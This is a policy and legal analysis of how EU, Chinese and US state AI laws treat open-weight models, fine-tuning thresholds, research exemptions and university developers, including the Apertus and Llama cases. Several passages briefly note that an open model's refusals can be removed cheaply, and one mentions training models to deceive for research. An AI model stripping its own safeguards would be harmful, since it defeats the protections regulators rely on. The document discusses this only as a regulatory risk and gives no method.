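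The rule helps universities and small companies, which can fine-tune even the largest open models without becoming providers. It's weaker as a safety measure, because compute poorly predicts how much a modification changes the risk. Removing a model's refusals takes very little compute, as Özcan and colleagues noted, and may raise the risk far more than a long training run on ordinary text. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. The Commission reasons that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above the threshold will change the risk. This suggests that the provider should anticipate smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals, before it publishes the weights.

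### The rules applied to one model

Suppose an American company trains a model with the same size and data as Llama 3.1 405B, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and publishes the weights in Europe in late 2026 under a licence with the same user cap as Llama's. The cap disqualifies the licence from the open-source exemption, and the compute puts the model above the systemic-risk threshold, so the company has all the duties in the table above.

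Releasing a model with systemic risk under Apache 2.0 would not change its provider's duties. Apache 2.0 is a common open-source licence that permits commercial use, modification and redistribution, and it meets the Act's licence condition, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk under any licence.

The licence would matter if the company persuaded the Commission that the model was no longer among the most advanced. That argument is plausible for a model of that size in late 2026, though compute at nearly four times the threshold would count against it. If the Commission agreed, the Apache version would qualify for the open-source exemption. The version with the user cap would lose its systemic-risk duties but still need documentation and a European representative.

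A university then fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

The university would become a provider if its training used more than a third of the original model's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. It uses about one five-thousandth of that. To reach the threshold, the university would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion more tokens, a third of the original text. If it did not know the original compute and could not estimate it, a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would apply, which it would reach after about 1.4 trillion tokens.

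The exemption does make a difference for a smaller model, such as one with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Licence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | User cap | All duties |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Apache 2.0 | All duties |
| Fine-tune of the above on 1 billion tokens | Apache 2.0 | The university does not become a provider |
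| Further training of the above on 6 trillion tokens | Apache 2.0 | The university becomes a provider with systemic-risk duties |
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | User cap | Ordinary duties, no exemption |
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Apache 2.0 | Copyright policy and training summary only |

The last two results assume that the Commission has not designated the smaller model and that its developer meets the conditions on monetisation and publication.

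### Open-washing

Open-washing means presenting a model as open while withholding important parts of it or restricting its use. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse studied the practice in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024) by rating more than 45 text and image generators on 14 dimensions, including training data, documentation, licensing and means of access. Many models that their makers called open-source were open-weight at best, and many providers withheld information about their training and fine-tuning data.

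Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argued that the AI Act's exemption gives companies another reason to claim openness. They also argued that openness has several parts and comes in degrees, so regulators should not judge it by a single feature such as the licence. Otherwise, a developer could release the weights under an open licence, keep everything else secret and still get the exemption.

The Commission's guidelines address part of the problem. A company can no longer claim the exemption by calling its model "open" if it caps the number of users or forbids commercial use. To qualify, it must also publish usable information about the model along with the weights.

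An exempt developer may hide its training code and most details of its data. The Act's justification for the exemption, in recital 102, is that a model with public weights, architecture and usage information is already highly transparent. That reasoning is weak for the technical documentation, which regulators would use to learn how a developer trained and tested the model. They cannot recover most of this information from the weights. A developer that publishes its weights can therefore avoid documenting a training process it wants to keep secret.

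Every provider has to publish a training summary, which is supposed to fill some of the gap. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (August 2026) reports that many laboratories had supplied only sketchy information about their data or none at all. How far the Act curbs open-washing now depends a good deal on whether the Commission enforces the duty to publish these summaries.

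One argument for the Commission's simpler test is that a small developer can tell from its own licence whether its model qualifies, while a score across 14 dimensions would lead to disputes over borderline cases. But the Commission could have kept a yes-or-no test and still required the training code or a fuller account of the data. That would have limited the exemption to developers who give researchers more to examine, such as Ai2 and EleutherAI.

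### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties.

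Euractiv reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with European copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the companies had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions. Open-source developers must also publish the form, so the exemption would not have protected them from these requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies. Meta and Mistral, which have both published open-weight models, were among those that did not immediately tell Euractiv whether the Commission had contacted them.

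No open-weight provider appears to have been publicly named in an enforcement action by early December 2026. The visible pressure was on OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their security and risk assessments.

In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls a recall the strongest measure in the Act. A recall would be much less effective against an open-weight model, because it wouldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

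Fines may worry small open developers more. According to the European Commission, the maximum is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A non-profit laboratory with a budget of €5 million could therefore in theory be fined three times its budget. The Commission has promised a proportionate approach and says it may treat commitments under the Code of Practice as a mitigating factor. Developers who don't follow the code can expect more requests for information, which could affect Meta, which declined to sign it in July 2025.

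#### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The official consolidated text of 27 July leaves the exemption for open-source models in Article 53(2) unchanged. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The same delay applies to open-source developers of these systems.

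From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban applies to open-source systems too, because Article 2(12) does not exempt prohibited systems.

#### Which open-weight models pose systemic risk

Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. No list appears to be public yet, so outsiders have to infer a model's status from its training compute. They can count an open-weight model's parameters, but they usually depend on the developer for the number of training tokens.

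Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest case. Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply, as do all providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. Osborne cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 25 models above the threshold in February 2025. One of them was Mistral Large 2, which would also have failed the exemption's licence test because Mistral had published its weights under a licence that barred commercial use.

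A strong open model can also fall outside the systemic-risk category because its training used too little compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-V3 with open weights in December 2024. The company says the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of the threshold, although DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of leading closed models at the time. The Commission could still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, and the model would then lose any exemption it had.

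Verification is a weakness for both open and closed models. In November 2026, signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, including The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Regulators could at least run the tests on open-weight models themselves without asking for access.

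## Research exemptions in EU and Chinese law

The EU AI Act's open-source exemption applies to models that a developer has already published, while its research exemptions mostly apply before publication. The research exemptions depend on what the developer is doing, so company and university laboratories can both use them. China's rules for generative AI go further and exempt anyone who does not offer a service to the public.

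### Three provisions in the AI Act

| Provision | What it leaves out of the Act | When the protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models made and used only for scientific research | When the system or model gains another purpose |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development of any system or model | When the developer places it on the market or puts it into service |
| Article 3(63) | Models in research, development or prototyping, which do not count as general-purpose models | When the developer places the model on the market |

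Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, exempts AI systems and models that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. The word "sole" makes the exemption narrow, because it excludes a model that a university builds partly for science and partly for local companies. Recital 25, available in the AI Act Explorer, adds that other AI systems remain subject to the Act even if people use them for research, so a commercial chatbot does not become exempt when a chemist uses it to plan experiments.

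Article 2(8) is much broader. It exempts a company that is training and testing a model it intends to sell, but does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 3(63) has a similar effect through its definition of a general-purpose AI model. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the clause excluding models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", so even a very large model is not legally a general-purpose model at that stage.

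Recital 97 confirms that a provider's duties for a model begin when it places the model on the market. Because first uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, the research exemptions stop applying to a laboratory's model on the day the laboratory publishes the weights.

For the most capable models, it is less clear when obligations begin. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that the Code of Practice requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A company that plans to release such a model therefore cannot sensibly leave its safety work until release, even though Article 2(8) appears to put its earlier research outside the Act.

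The EU's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended other parts of Articles 2 and 3 in July 2026 but did not change these three provisions.

### What counts as scientific research

The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which gets only the temporary exemption in Article 2(8). That exemption covers both kinds of research until somebody puts the model to use, so the distinction matters only from then on.

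Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes developing a product and scaling up its production, for example in a pilot plant. This suggests that AI research could be tested by its scale and its purpose.

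Researchers who train a small model to behave deceptively so that they can study deception would pass both tests, as would researchers who train a model to learn how its internal computations work. A company that develops a better training method for its next chatbot would fail the purpose test.

The test of scale is hard to defend. Pistillo gives the Large Hadron Collider as an example of very large-scale science, and the EU's data protection regulation includes privately funded work in its description of scientific research and doesn't mention size. Purpose is a better test but still uncertain, since a company can publish a discovery as science and use it in a product a year later. A laboratory that relies on Article 2(6) would be wise to record why it built the model and who may use it.

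### Apertus before and after release

Apertus is a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The first version came out in September 2025 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens. For the larger model, the usual estimate gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

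This is 63 times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model and 63% of the threshold for systemic risk.

Articles 2(8) and 3(63) of the EU AI Act covered the universities' work on Apertus before its release. Article 2(6), which exempts models developed solely for scientific research and development, probably did not, because Xu and colleagues say Apertus is also meant to give developers a foundation for products and services. The universities therefore relied on the same protection as a company preparing a commercial model.

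The team also gave the weights of version 1.5 to 15 outside organisations a month before its release, so that about 50 engineers and other experts could check whether it was ready to use. This looks like testing under Article 2(8), provided the organisations did not use the model to serve customers. Universities that share early versions with partners could put that condition in writing.

Being outside the EU does not exempt the universities that released Apertus. The model also came out about a month too late for the extra time that the European Commission gives older models, so any duties applied from its release.

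The universities could still argue that they had not placed Apertus on the market, because a free scientific release is not commercial. Article 3(10) defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's example of a public repository counts against this argument, and so does Apertus's stated aim of supporting products.

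If the Act does apply, Apertus's Apache 2.0 licence qualifies it for the open-source exemption, and the universities need only adopt a copyright policy and publish a training summary. But users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the models. If that policy restricts use, the universities may have to show that its restrictions meet the Commission's conditions for safety terms.

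#### What the makers did to comply

The Apertus team did more than these two duties require. Xu and colleagues report that it used only openly available data, removed personal information and excluded sources licensed only for research or non-commercial use. If a website owner blocked crawlers, the team also removed copies of the site's pages collected in earlier years. During training, it left some tokens out of the error calculation, which makes the model less likely to memorise passages word for word.

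The team noted that it was not technically possible to apply the opt-outs to some of the image collections added in version 1.5. Those collections record only the address of the server hosting an image, so the team could not tell which website had published it. A company with more money would face the same problem if it used those collections.

The team published a training summary using the Commission's template and voluntarily added a document based on the transparency and copyright parts of the Code of Practice. It does not claim that either satisfies a legal duty. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) gave the first version's summary 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness, the highest scores of any summary it assessed. Bielik, a model from the open collaboration SpeakLeash, scored 88.0% and 71.1%. Two universities and a public computing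 centre could evidently handle this paperwork, but few academic groups have as many staff.

The team also tested release candidates for dangerous uses, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Because anyone can remove an open model's refusals, the team tested versions with the refusals removed and gave outside evaluators access to them. A single risk that was both serious and likely could have stopped the release. The Act requires tests of this kind only for models with systemic risk. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main protection against misuse of Apertus is its limited ability, a protection that will weaken as universities train stronger models.

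Atkinson objects that open-source laboratories measure themselves against commercial companies and build models that work much like commercial ones. The AI Act largely avoids this problem because a university that publishes a model loses its research exemption and must meet the same conditions as a company that publishes one.

### How close universities are to the thresholds

For Apertus 1.5, the 70-billion-parameter model from the first version was trained on about 2 trillion more tokens, which added roughly 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission also counts the compute that produced the original weights, so the total is about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 71% of the systemic-risk threshold.

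A model of this size would reach the threshold after about 24 trillion tokens, compared with 17 trillion so far. A model with 100 billion parameters would pass it after 17 trillion. The team cut its planned training of the larger model by half to free up computers for the next Apertus project. If that project is even moderately bigger, the universities will have to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties that Meta and OpenAI have.

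The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is much higher, about 14 times the compute used to train Apertus 1.5, so New York's exemption for universities currently makes little difference to academic training.

Apertus is also far from typical. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version, acknowledges a grant from the national supercomputing centre, which later allocated 9 million GPU-hours to the Apertus 1.5 project. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a university without such a grant would have to pay $18 million for the same computing time.

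Most academic groups adapt existing models, and the thresholds allow them to modify those models substantially. If another university had trained the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model on 2 trillion more tokens, it would have used about 13% of the original compute. That is well below the one-third at which the Commission would normally treat the university as a new provider.

### China's filing system

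China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots. The provider tests its own service and submits the results with other documents. The regulator's provincial office reviews them and may test the service itself. The national office then decides whether to accept the filing. An application that only connects to a model already on file can go through a simpler local registration.

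A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in February 2024. A provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers would ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of harmless ones. The forbidden topics included political content as well as dangerous information, so passing the tests does not show that a model is safe from catastrophic misuse.

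The Measures use the term "filing", and the older algorithm rules they refer to let a provider file up to ten working days after launch. But companies have generally waited for clearance before launching. Baidu, for example, opened Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after the regulator had cleared it. In practice the system works as an approval rule for public services, much as American pesticide "registration" works as a licence. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

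### Who falls outside the Chinese rules

Article 2 of the Measures excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it as a service to the public in mainland China. A university can therefore train a model of any size and study it without a filing. The April 2023 draft had no such exclusion.

A laboratory that publishes weights but runs no service also appears to be outside the Measures. They define a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface that lets other software send requests to the model. Weights do nothing until someone runs them. A company that downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot has to complete the assessment and filing.

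The EU's approach is almost the reverse, since a laboratory can take on duties just by uploading a model. In China, the regulator examines the chatbot after the weights are public, which is too late to stop a dangerous open model from spreading.

The Measures have no compute threshold either. A small university group may need a filing if it puts a chatbot on a public website, while a group that keeps a much larger model in the laboratory does not. The Measures would have required nothing for training Apertus or publishing its weights, but a public Apertus chatbot in China would have needed clearance.

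Under the 2024 technical document, companies that built services on someone else's foundation model were to choose one already on file. This put some indirect pressure on open developers, since a laboratory that wanted Chinese companies to use its weights had a reason to get the model filed or to work with a company that would file it.

Chinese researchers must also follow separate rules on scientific ethics, in force since December 2023, which require an ethics committee to review certain research before it begins. A panel of outside experts must also review projects involving algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. A university may thus need approval for an experiment even though the Interim Measures do not apply to it.

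### Drafts of a Chinese AI law

Some Chinese scholars have proposed licensing AI earlier, at the development stage. A group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in August 2023 and a second version in April 2024. Under the model law, the government would draw up a "negative list" of higher-risk AI. Anyone developing or providing AI on the list would need a permit, while providers of other AI would only have to file with the government. Because the permit covers development, a university could need one for a model it never released.

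The second version was more lenient about open-source developers' liability. A developer who gave away some of the components needed to build AI, and publicly explained their functions and risks, would not be liable. A developer who gave away a complete open-source system could have their liability reduced or removed if they had taken safety measures and had a compliance system that met national standards. These provisions concern liability after release, so an open-source developer working on listed AI would still need a permit.

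Another group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft in March 2024. The draft proposed heavier duties for "critical" AI and lighter treatment for open source. Both drafts are proposals by academics and have no legal force.

The State Council, China's cabinet, included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but China had not enacted a comprehensive one by late 2026. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added general support for AI research and called for better ethics rules and risk monitoring, but it did not create a licence for developing models.

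### A university working for a company

If a company pays a university to train a language model for customer service, Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts the training and testing, regardless of who funds them. Article 2(6) is unlikely to apply, since the model is meant for a product.

If the company then sells the model under its own name, the company is the provider, because the definition in Article 3(3) includes an organisation that "has" a model developed and places it on the market. It is less clear who the provider is if the university supplies the model under its own name for the company's commercial use. The university may then have placed the model on the market itself, and it cannot claim the open-source exemption unless it also publishes the weights. In a joint project, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, so a university that leads the project for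 academic reasons could take on the provider's legal duties.

China's rule is easier to apply here. The Measures do not cover the university because it does not serve the public, but the company must complete the assessment and filing before it opens the service to customers. If only the company's employees use the model, neither the university nor the company needs to file. The Measures are less clear about a company that sells access only to other businesses, because they cover programming interfaces but do not precisely define "the public".

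Neither EU nor Chinese law lets a company keep a university's research exemption for a product it releases to the public. Both let a company do early development in its own laboratory without the duties that come with release, so it gains little by moving that work to a university.

### A powerful model that stays inside the company

Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keeps it private and has its staff use it to design the next model.

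The company could argue that the EU's duties for general-purpose models do not apply. Article 2(1)(a) brings AI systems under the Act when a provider puts them into service, but mentions general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Article 3(63) excludes models still in development before they are placed on the market.

Pistillo finds this unconvincing. Staff normally use a model through a system with an interface, tools and permission to run code. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into such a system. Otherwise the Act could cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable models.

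*Recital 97* also contains an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise treats a model as covered if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service. Designing the next commercial model may count as such a process, but the company could argue that its current products work without it.

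The case for coverage is reasonable but depends heavily on a recital, which cannot override the articles of an EU law. A company that uses the model only in California could also deny that it has put anything into service in the EU, unless it has staff there who use the system or its output. Pistillo considers the question open. If the company uses the model in Europe, Article 2(6) would offer little protection, because designing a commercial successor is product-oriented research.

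The company does not have to file under China's Interim Measures, because Article 2 excludes companies that do not serve the public, however capable their models are. The negative list in Zhou's draft could cover the company's model, but only if the government put that kind of development on the list. Anderljung and colleagues gave the theft of unreleased models as a reason for development licences. China's current rules do not address such theft, and the EU's do so only if the broader reading of the Act is correct.

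## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

American states have regulated the most powerful AI models before Congress. The first serious attempt was California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Open-source developers and academics campaigned against it, Wiener amended it repeatedly, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws, which Congress could still override.

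SB 1047 would not have required developers to get official approval before training or releasing a model. But it would have made some releases illegal, which none of the three later laws does.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but the dollar threshold could rise only with inflation. The cost test would therefore have mattered more as chips became cheaper. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million and the price then halved, a developer would need 2 × 10^26 FLOP to reach $100 million.

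Few open or academic developers were anywhere near these figures. Even Llama 3.1 405B would have been outside the bill.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", record the tests used in that assessment, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

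The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. California's Attorney General could sue, and a court could order the developer to stop. If a violation caused injury or damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

The bill did not exempt universities, but it imposed fewer duties on research than on release. A laboratory that only trained and evaluated a covered model would have avoided the duties that applied before release, though it would still have needed security measures, a shutdown capability and a safety and security protocol.

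### The objections and the amendments

An early version of the bill covered more models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, describes a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a second test that brought in models expected to perform about as well. The second test was a problem for small developers because training methods improve, so a university might match a 2024 frontier model a few years later with far less compute. Wiener dropped this test and added the $100 million one. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August.

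#### Shutting down copies

A developer cannot shut down a model that strangers have already downloaded, so a strict shutdown duty would have amounted to a ban on open weights. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared that somebody could delete it.

Wiener had largely fixed this by then. The June amendments limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, and the final definition of a "full shutdown" covers only the training run and the models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so copies on other people's machines do not count. Part of Li's worry still applied to rented computers, because the operators of large data centres would have needed to be able to cut off any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model.

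#### Liability for what others do

Limiting the shutdown duty left open who would be responsible for downloaded copies. Miller (2024) reported in *Controversial California AI safety bill raises concerns about future of open-source products* that developers and their investors thought it unreasonable to hold open-source developers liable when they weren't seeking a profit and couldn't control how others used their technology. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face urged Newsom to consider the harm to open source. The AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta whose members include universities, also opposed the bill.

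Wiener replied that the bill covered only the largest developers and required the safety testing they had already promised to do. In August he also softened the legal standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm. The same amendments removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state and a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Several of these changes were made in response to a letter from Anthropic, so they weren't mainly concessions to open-source developers.

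The objection still partly applied after the amendments. The bill required a developer to take reasonable care over all derivatives of its model, including those it no longer controlled, and to test what people could do by modifying it. The bill also voided contract terms that waived liability for violations or shifted it to users. Open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 disclaim nearly all liability, but those disclaimers would not have protected the developer from claims under the bill.

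The bill helped open developers considerably by excluding harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, including in AI models too small for the bill to cover. A developer could therefore have defended a release by showing that smaller public models already gave the same dangerous instructions.

#### Fine-tuning

Start-ups that customise open models feared the bill would treat them as developers. The final text did so only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model and the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Wiener presented the cost test, added in August, as protection for start-ups. At the price used above, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs $30 million, far more than most companies or universities spend on fine-tuning.

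SB 1047's list of "covered model derivatives" included copies fine-tuned with compute below the threshold, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars to remove its refusals was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since they required developers to test for the removal of safeguards. A court might have found that the original model enabled any resulting harm, but an open developer would have had a credible argument against liability.

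#### Academic research

Li warned that the bill would damage academic research as well as open source. Faculty and students at the University of California and other universities in the state argued similarly in an open letter that the bill would discourage companies from releasing the open models that researchers studied.

The sponsors could point out that almost no university would ever train a covered model. The bill also offered academics the prospect of CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would widen access to computing power and sit within the University of California if possible. A consortium would have planned the cluster. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have included two academics with AI expertise and a member of the open-source community. But the CalCompute provisions would have taken effect only if the legislature funded them, and they required the state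 only to plan the cluster, not to build it.

These replies dealt with research that universities do on their own models. They were less convincing about access to other developers' models, which was the faculty's main concern. A laboratory that studies a company's open-weight model needs the company to publish it, and the company would still have had the full set of duties. The effect on research would have depended on whether companies like Meta stopped publishing their largest models, which nobody could know before the bill took effect.

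### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. As the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) highlighted, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He thought this approach could give the public a false sense of security.

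Newsom also wanted a law based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's veto gave open-source developers the result they wanted, but his reasons for it do not help them much. He criticised the bill's high thresholds, which would have kept most of these developers outside its scope. A law that met his objection would cover smaller models, including many more open and academic ones.

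Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, which Li helped lead. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations.

### What the enacted laws kept

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but dropped the $100 million cost test, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk. It kept CalCompute as a planning exercise, again dependent on funding. The legislature addressed Newsom's point about small models only by noting that they might become dangerous and that it might then need another law.

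SB 53 divides developers by revenue. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer", and one with annual gross revenues above $500 million, including those of its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer". The July 2025 draft had a revenue threshold of $100 million, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added to spare smaller start-ups. It would also have required annual audits from 2030 and made developers disclose whether they could still shut a model down, but neither requirement is in the final law.

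The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter than the final one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it also covered developers who spent at least $5 million on distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce the abilities of a frontier model. This could have included an open-weight developer whose own training run used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

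Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators, and she signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text replaces nearly all of the original with California's definitions and drops the distillation test.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes all three laws as focused on transparency and reporting, with few substantive limits on how companies develop or release models. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0, which suggests that this approach is much less controversial than SB 1047 was.

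The three laws share the thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million, and differ mainly in these respects:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing and fee for large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
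| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Exemption for universities | None | Academic research at colleges in the state | None |

The filing in New York and Illinois is a form of registration, though it slightly resembles a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the state does not judge the model. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

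#### How the laws treat open weights

None of the three exempts open-source or open-weight models. They define deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. An open developer above the compute threshold must therefore publish the same transparency report as a closed one.

The later laws' duties fit open release much better than SB 1047's did. Large developers must describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, so the security duty does not conflict with later publication. The deadlines for reporting an incident start when a developer discovers or learns of it, which matters because an open developer may never hear about misuse on somebody else's computer.

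In one respect, however, open developers are worse off than under SB 1047. The newer laws also exclude harm from information that is already public, but only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can point to a textbook or website, but not to another open model that already gives the same answer.

### New York's exemption for universities

The RAISE Act's academic exemption survived the amendments, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms, but its terms changed. The amended New York State Senate text exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York State" to the extent that they are "engaging in academic research regarding artificial intelligence models". It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of universities in the state.

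The exemption now applies only to universities in New York. A model that Columbia trains for research is exempt, but Stanford would have to comply if it trained a similar model and made it available in New York. There is no obvious safety reason for the distinction.

The words "to the extent" limit the exemption to the research, so a university that sells access to a model can't rely on it for that business. The law does not specify whether publishing the model's weights counts as research. Academics normally publish their results, so a university could call the release part of its research, but the release also gives companies a product they can use.

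The amendments also removed a rule that, as Baker McKenzie explains, gave a large developer's duties to anyone who acquired full intellectual property rights in a university's frontier model. The amended law defines a frontier developer as someone who trained the model. Suppose a university in New York trains a model above the threshold and transfers all its rights to a start-up, which sells access to it. Possibly neither would have any duties under the law, because the start-up did not train the model and the university can say that it did only research.

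The exemption for Empire AI is even broader because it isn't limited to research. These gaps matter little while academic models stay far below the threshold, but they would become important if a state consortium acquired enough chips to train a frontier model.

### What a university or non-profit would owe elsewhere

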